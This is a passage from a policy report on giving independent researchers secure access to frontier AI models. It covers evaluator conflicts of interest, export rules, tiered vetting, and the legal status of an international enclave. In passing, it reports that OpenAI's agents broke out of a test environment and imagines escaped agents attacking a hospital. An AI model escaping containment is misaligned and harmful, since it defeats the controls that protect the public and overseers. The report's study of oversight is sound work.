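Both approaches leave the evaluator dependent on the developer, Apollo for its next contract and METR for its next invitation. Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, but *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better. With pooled funding, evaluators would no longer depend on the developer's fees, but the developer would still control access unless someone else decided which evaluators to invite back.

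The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, has a written standard for independence called AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It also argues that the standard is too lenient about family and friends, and that it allows an evaluator's donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

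He illustrates this with an invented founder who gives his shares to his sister, leaves their company and starts an evaluation group. Their father funds the group and has also been asked to invest in the company. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a well-paid job with new shares. A form whose only question was "Do you own shares in this company?" would not reveal any of this.

Most of these gaps are easy to close by asking more questions. The hope of future access is harder to deal with because every evaluator who wants to return has it, even those with no other ties.

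### The case against METR

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) is the strongest attack on METR's independence. It was published soon after Dario Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators, whom he had compared to supervisors inside banks. SE Gyges thinks the comparison is absurd, because a bank supervisor has legal authority while Anthropic can throw METR out.

Much of the evidence about social ties comes from METR itself. It has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that financial auditors with such ties would probably have to withdraw.

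The argument about money is less direct. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. SE Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof.

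SE Gyges also points out that METR had only about 35 employees to watch a company with thousands. METR can probably afford to grow, since its *Updates* lists about $71 million in funding commitments raised in the six months to August. But if it recruits from AI companies for expertise, it will add to the ties its critics complain about.

SE Gyges is right about authority. METR's terms at Anthropic improved in October, but they still depend on a contract rather than a law. The evidence on bias is mixed. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence and methods, which a captured evaluator would be less likely to do. But it has also acknowledged leaving out some unflattering claims to protect its relations with companies, and outsiders can't judge how much that mattered. SE Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to examine its conflicts of interest and publish the result. That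 would cost little and help readers more than METR's promise to disclose any conflicts it can't remove.

### A small field

Replacing METR with people who have no ties to the leading AI companies would be difficult. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), published by Axios, reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to those companies. One lead investigator of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR.

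AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models. Both points are true, but they are reasons to manage researchers' ties to those companies.

The alternatives also have weaknesses. Contractors such as Booz Allen already evaluate AI systems for clients, but they may want more business from the companies they assess. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review one another's models. Rivals would be competent and have no reason to flatter, but they would be among the riskiest reviewers to trust with secrets.

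An enclave's operators could instead judge the independence of the team as a whole. A former employee who knows where to look could work with a professor who has no ties to the company. Both would see the same evidence, and either could publish a dissent.

### When showing someone a screen is an export

Nationality can exclude a researcher who passes every other check. Under US export rules, letting a foreign national see controlled technology or source code inside the United States, even on a screen, can count as exporting it to her country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The rule is based on her most recent citizenship or permanent residency, and it doesn't apply to US permanent residents. The developer needs a licence only for certain combinations of technology and country.

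In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added the weights of the most powerful closed models to its control list, setting the threshold at 10^26 training operations. In May, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, it announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to repeal it. So there is probably no general export control specific to weights now. But governments do restrict some models in other ways. METR's August security report mentions models with "government restrictions on access", without naming them. An enclave would have to check the rules for each model and each visitor.

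Promising to publish the findings might not avoid the problem. US rules exempt the results of fundamental research that scientists are free to publish, but not controlled technology that a company shows them for the research.

These limits affect some groups more than others:

- A student may have no former employers and few publications, so a clean background check says little about her. She could start with less sensitive work and build a record. Her university could vouch for her and lose some of its own access if she broke the rules. She would also need an agreed way for her examiners to see the evidence.
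- A Chinese researcher faces the suspicion that her government could force her to help its intelligence services, perhaps by threatening relatives. That risk is real, but a ban on all Chinese citizens would exclude many able researchers and do nothing about an American with large debts. It would be better to assess each person and withhold particular material where the law or a specific threat requires it.
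- An official of an international body works for that body, but the deemed-export rule still goes by her nationality. A team from six countries might need a licence for two members, and the others couldn't freely discuss what they had seen with those two until it arrived.

### The insider who passed the checks

Developers can't be sure of their own staff either. TechSpot reported that on 9 October 2026 the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The engineer pleaded not guilty, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng.

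If the accusation is true, OpenAI's checks failed to stop someone it had hired and allowed into the building. A developer that demands certainty about visitors would hold them to a standard its own employees can't meet. Checks also become outdated, because someone who was honest when admitted may later run into debt, develop a grudge or receive an offer from a rival. An enclave should repeat its checks and plan for the possibility that one approved person is dishonest.

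### Matching the checks to the access

Someone who only sends prompts to a released model shouldn't need the scrutiny given to someone who reads its training records. A workable scheme might have four tiers, each adding to the checks before it:

| Tier | What the researcher can reach | Checks added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A released model, with more prompts than the public gets | Identity, employer, funding and signed rules |
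| 2 | Unreleased models, versions without refusal training, and fine-tuning | References, a practical test, secrecy training and a review of her organisation's security |
| 3 | Weights and activations, inside the guarded room | Background check, export check, and no shares in the developer or a rival |
| 4 | Training methods, architecture and unpublished plans | Interview, separate approval for each subject, and limits on similar work for rivals |

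Training methods rank above the weights in sensitivity because a visitor can remember them. METR also puts information about architecture and training in its most sensitive category, above access to unreleased models.

Any limits on the jobs researchers take later would have to be narrow, because California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop people from taking a job. The enclave could still require researchers to report job talks with any developer and to step away from the project during those talks.

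Applicants at every tier should declare their employers and funders over the past five years, any job offers, and any close relationships with the developer's staff. Owning shares in the developer, having a pending job offer from it, or having a partner whose work is under review should disqualify an applicant from the project. A past job at the developer or a friendship with its staff should normally require only disclosure.

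Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for tiered access and need-to-know approval. The developer knows which secrets matter, but this arrangement would let it reject its critics on security grounds. An independent admissions office would be better, and the fund that pays the enclave's referee could also pay for it. Researchers from several institutions could judge competence, and a government agency or screening firm could do the background checks. The office would judge conflicts of interest and make the final decision.

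The developer should still be able to object to a named person. There is a precedent in international nuclear inspections, where a country can refuse a particular inspector and the International Atomic Energy Agency then proposes another. If repeated refusals obstruct inspections, the agency's governing board can take up the matter. A developer could have ten days to explain a security objection, and the enclave's neutral referee would decide whether it was justified. The office should publish how many objections each developer makes, so that outsiders can notice if a company repeatedly objects to its critics.

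## Where an international enclave could stand, and under whose law

An enclave that admits researchers from several countries must be in one of those countries or spread across several. Its location determines which police can enter, which courts can demand the researchers' notes, and whether a copy of the model has to leave its home country.

| Site | Who controls the door | Whose courts can demand the data | Do the weights cross a border? | Who can shut it |
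|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's premises | The developer | Those of the developer's country | No | The developer or its government |
| National AI institute | The institute | Those of the institute's country | Only if the developer is foreign | The institute's government |
| International body's own building | The head of the body | Normally not the host country's | Yes, unless the body is in the developer's country | The body, or the host country on agreed terms |
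| Linked rooms, with the weights in one | Each room's operator | Local courts at each site | No, but results do | Whoever runs the site with the weights |

At all four sites, the developer can end the research by withdrawing its model, unless a contract or law prevents this. Courts in the developer's home country can also order it to hand over anything it holds itself.

The developer's premises are the simplest choice because the weights stay where they are. But the developer then controls everything, as Anthropic and OpenAI do with their embedded evaluators, and a foreign researcher who is refused a visa can't take part.

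### What national institutes already share

In 2024 Britain and the United States agreed to test models together and share access to them, according to *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Later that year, before OpenAI released o1, the two countries' institutes each ran their own tests on it and then shared their initial findings (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). OpenAI saw the findings before the release, according to NIST. OpenAI apparently gave the institutes access without handing over the weights.

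The British institute later got deeper access, which OpenAI says included unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some safety restrictions removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor safety. OpenAI also switched off some protections during testing so that the institute could examine others separately.

Tests involving more countries have used less sensitive material. NIST reports that in autumn 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran three benchmarks on Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights are public. A later exercise involved eight countries and the European Commission. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes about 1,500 tasks that tested whether AI agents would commit fraud or leak personal information. Singapore ran most of these tests. Other institutes translated the tasks and judged the agents' behaviour in their own languages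 (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*).

The extra countries were useful. Two AI models also judged the results and disagreed with the human judges in about 23% and 28% of cases, usually because the AI judges were too lenient. But people can judge results from transcripts, without access to a model's weights or internals.

In February 2026 the international network of AI safety institutes was still discussing what information its members should share, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026). UK AISI (2026) lists ten members, not including China or Switzerland. The British and American institutes have assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, but Chinese researchers have no institute in the network through which to examine an American model.

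### When the host answers to the White House

A national institute can protect an enclave from the developer's influence, but not from the influence of its own government. The US institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the Commerce Department. In February, under an earlier name, it promised to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the international network, according to NIST. Such advocacy is normal for a government agency, but it would be awkward for the host of an international enclave.

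In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, cited two unnamed former officials who said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent leader. It had also stopped publishing its AI safety reports, and Congress had started asking why in August.

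Critics worry that the White House could alter or soften findings to please the industry. Others think closer ties could bring the centre more attention and money. It needs the money, since its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The report gives no example of an altered finding, but once a host stops publishing, foreign researchers can't tell whether it found nothing or withheld its findings.

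Britain could put its own institute under similar pressure, because the institute is also part of the government. A country that wanted to host foreign researchers could pass a law giving the enclave's director a fixed term and researchers a right to publish after the security review. A later government could repeal the law, but it would have to do so in public.

### A building that the local police can't enter

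An international body can run its own building under a host-state agreement, a treaty that sets the body's legal status in the host country. CERN, the particle physics laboratory on the Swiss-French border, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna both do this.

The IAEA's agreement with Austria appears in the IAEA's *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the Republic of Austria* (1959). Its central provision is that the "headquarters seat shall be inviolable." Austrian officials can enter on duty only if the IAEA's director general consents, and they can't search or confiscate the agency's property. The agency's archives are also "inviolable wherever located."

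CERN has similar protection. Under a 2004 protocol, reprinted in the UK Government's *Protocol on the Privileges and Immunities of the European Organisation* (2007), "No agent of the public authorities may enter" without the director-general's express consent, though officials may assume consent in a fire if they can't ask in time. The protocol also covers documents "in whatever form held", whether CERN owns them or only holds them. An enclave needs the same wording because the developer would still own the weights. Switzerland's agreement with a demining centre in Geneva fits an enclave even better because it covers "data media" in the centre's possession (GICHD, 2003).

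Austrian law still applies inside the IAEA's headquarters, and Austrian courts have jurisdiction over what happens there, except where the agreement provides otherwise. The IAEA can make its own rules for the site where its work requires them, and these override conflicting Austrian law. If Austria objects, the IAEA's rule stands until the dispute is settled, if necessary by three arbitrators. An enclave with this power could ban phones or search visitors' bags even if local law restricted such searches.

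Staff also have immunity, but only for what they say and do in their jobs. The IAEA must waive this immunity when it obstructs justice and waiving it would not harm the agency's interests. Its officials must "co-operate at all times with the appropriate Austrian authorities", and the agency can't let anyone use its building to avoid arrest. CERN's agreements contain similar duties.

Switzerland kept more freedom to act alone in its agreement with CERN than Austria did in its treaty with the IAEA. Austria has to seek the IAEA's agreement on security measures that affect the treaty, and can't end the treaty alone while the headquarters stays in the country. The Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l'Organisation Européenne* (1955) doesn't limit Switzerland's right to take useful precautions for its security, and either side can end the agreement with two years'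 notice if talks on revising it fail. An enclave would probably prefer Austria's terms, but a country asked to accept a dangerous model might insist on Switzerland's.

CERN is a better precedent for an enclave's building than for its research. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the organization to publish its results or make them generally available, but an enclave has to keep some of its results secret.

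### The emergency clause at Seibersdorf

The IAEA's laboratories at Seibersdorf, south of Vienna, analyse samples that nuclear inspectors collect. Austria agreed to treat them as part of the headquarters but wanted extra safeguards because they handle radioactive material. The IAEA's *The Text of an Agreement Between the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1990) sets out the terms:

- Either side can request a joint inspection to check the laboratories' safety measures.
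- The IAEA must tell Austria without delay about any incident that may involve a radiation danger.
- If the IAEA can't control a grave and imminent danger, Austrian officials "may enter the Laboratories to take the necessary measures".
- Austrian law governs compensation for nuclear damage. Victims can claim directly against the IAEA's insurer in Austrian courts, and Austria guarantees the compensation.

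An AI enclave would need something similar. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in 2026, and no government would want to wait for a director's permission while agents from an enclave attacked a hospital. The agreement could let a small team of named officials enter to disconnect the machines, but not to copy the weights or read the researchers' files. Insurance would be harder to arrange, because insurers know much less about the likely cost of an escaped AI agent than about that of a radiation accident.

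### Orders that immunity doesn't stop

A host-state agreement binds the country that signed it but not other countries. If an American developer sent a model to Geneva, Switzerland could promise not to seize the weights, but the developer would still have to obey American law. American courts can order a company to hand over data it controls, even data stored abroad. The enclave should therefore keep its researchers' notes on machines that the developer can't access.

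The developer's government can also cut off research at an enclave in another country. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models "by any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States". RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and that the company suspended access for all customers to avoid compliance problems. A Geneva enclave that depended on Anthropic for access to those models would have had to stop its research, regardless of what Switzerland had promised.

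An export licence agreed before the weights leave the US could reduce this risk. It could specify the site, the types of research and the nationalities allowed, and give the enclave time to finish its work if the US government later withdrew permission. But the government might refuse to give up its power to stop access immediately, in which case the licence would offer little protection.

Immunity can also leave the developer unable to take the enclave to court. A group of construction companies claimed 430 million Swiss francs from CERN, and arbitrators awarded them 45 million. Switzerland's highest court refused to hear their appeal because CERN was immune, according to vLex's *Groupement d'Entreprises Fougerolle v CERN*. CERN's protocol now requires arbitration clauses in its written contracts with outside companies. A developer lending an enclave its most valuable asset would want such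 a clause and assurance that the enclave could pay an award.

### Keeping the weights at home

With linked rooms, the weights could stay in the United States while researchers in Geneva, Nairobi and Singapore studied the model through terminals like the Census Bureau's. Export rules might still apply, because the researchers' screens would show information from the model. The site holding the weights could also disconnect the other sites.

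Each room would also need its own legal arrangements. Even CERN, whose site covers only two neighbouring countries, lists separate agreements with Switzerland and France on its legal status, and three-way agreements on radiation safety, contractors and emergencies. Under the agreement on contractors, one country's rules for seconded workers cover all of a company's employees on a contract, wherever on the site they work. According to the Swiss Federal Council, these are the rules of the country where most of the work is expected to take place, and other areas of law still change at the border.

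An enclave with linked rooms in different countries could adopt one set of rules on secrecy, discipline and appeals for all its researchers, but the countries' criminal laws would still differ. If a researcher in Singapore used a stolen login to copy data from the American site, both countries might want to prosecute her.

Linked rooms seem the most realistic option for a first international enclave. A developer is more likely to open a terminal in Geneva than to send its weights there, and an international body could still choose the researchers and check the outputs. But researchers who need to write their own tools or fine-tune the model may have to travel to the main site, where they would be under the host government's control.

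### Working beside secrets

Nuclear inspectors often visit buildings that contain things they aren't allowed to see. A country with a uranium enrichment plant has to show that it isn't making material for a bomb, but the design of its centrifuges could help someone else build a bomb. The Additional Protocol, an agreement that most countries have with the IAEA, therefore allows managed access, which means the host can cover equipment, switch off displays or keep the inspectors to an agreed route. The inspectors must still be able to do the work needed for credible assurance that the country is hiding no nuclear activities.

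Sometimes even a measurement would reveal too much. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on ways to check that a sealed container held weapons plutonium without revealing details of a weapon's design:

1. Detectors measure the radiation coming from the container.
2. A computer inside a shielded box compares the readings with agreed limits.
3. The inspector sees only a green or red light, and the machine discards the readings.

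The host worries that the machine will secretly save the readings, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show green. The two sides can address both fears by agreeing on the design, building several identical machines, and letting the inspector randomly choose one to use and another to take apart. The project produced prototypes, but they never went into routine use.

Under managed access, a developer could cover a whiteboard about an unreleased product or remove customers' names from a log when researchers visit its offices. If it withheld a model's architecture, it would have to offer another way to answer the researcher's question, such as having an engineer run her experiment while she watched. Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI can report what a company withheld, but the published terms give them no right to a substitute.

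The red and green lights would work less well for AI. Physicists know what radiation plutonium gives off, but nobody knows of a reliable sign that a model is deceptive. A sealed machine could check whether a model answers more than 5% of an agreed set of dangerous questions, but it would miss any danger the questions didn't cover, so researchers would still need to explore the model first.

### Proposals for an international centre

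The best-known proposals mostly concern who would run a centre and who would pay for it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Lewis Ho and colleagues, 2023) proposed an AI Safety Project, modelled partly on CERN, that would bring leading researchers together and give them large amounts of computing power. The project would get access to models through agreements with the companies that build them, so a company could refuse. An enclave could provide the place and rules for access under such agreements.

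Other plans would not require asking companies for access to their models. The same year, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), a highly secure body that would be the only one allowed to develop advanced AI. Its researchers could study its models freely because the consortium would own them, but every member country would first have to stop its companies from developing advanced AI. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published a plan for a European "CERN for AI" that would also develop its own models.

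A centre with its own models could give foreign researchers much better access than Anthropic or OpenAI does. It would still need outside access to the companies' models, because a billion people use them and findings about one developer's model may not apply to another's.

### A leak in Geneva

Suppose an American developer lends a model to an international body in Geneva whose agreement with Switzerland copies CERN's. A Chinese researcher working there photographs two pages about how the developer trained the model. That evening, at her flat, she sends the photographs to a former colleague in Beijing.

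American law mattered before she arrived because, if the pages contained controlled technology, the developer might have needed an export licence to show them to her, even in Geneva. Under its agreement with CERN, however, Switzerland must help people CERN invites to enter the country, whatever their nationality. She could therefore have been allowed into Geneva without being allowed to see the pages.

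Once she sends the pictures, Switzerland has the most direct claim. Betraying trade secrets is a crime under its criminal code, and passing business secrets to foreign recipients is a separate offence. The second offence requires a connection to Switzerland, and her lawyer could argue that an American company's training methods have none.

Swiss police could search her flat, but they would need the director's consent to collect the access logs from the building. She might also claim immunity, since CERN's agreement protects experts for acts done as part of their work. Photographing secret pages against the rules shouldn't count as part of her work, and the director would have a duty to waive her immunity if it obstructed justice and the organization's interests allowed a waiver. If the enclave had the same terms as the IAEA has with Austria, she might also be immune from arrest where her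 work required it, which could delay the police and give her time to leave.

American investigators would have to ask the Swiss authorities for help to question her colleagues in Geneva, because Swiss law makes it a crime to carry out official acts for a foreign state on Swiss soil without permission. American trade-secret law generally covers a foreigner's theft abroad only if part of the crime took place in the United States. Prosecutors might argue that part of it did if her message passed through an American server. American export law reaches further because it can apply to American technology abroad, but Switzerland might refuse to extradite her for breaking another country's trade rules.

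If she reached China, the case would probably be over, because China does not extradite its own citizens. An American court could order her colleague to return the pictures, but he might break Chinese law by complying, because it forbids people to give foreign courts data stored in China without official approval. Chinese law also requires citizens to help the intelligence services, so he might have to show the pictures to his own government.

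The developer would want compensation from the body, but the body would be immune from ordinary lawsuits in Switzerland. Arbitrators would instead have to decide whether it had been careless and how much two pages of training methods were worth.

The body could settle some of this before admitting anyone. It could get American approval for each researcher and write into her contract that copying secret material is never part of her work. The director could agree to decide on immunity within 24 hours and to give Swiss police the relevant access logs after a suspected theft. The developer and the body could also agree on a maximum payment for a leak and insure against it.
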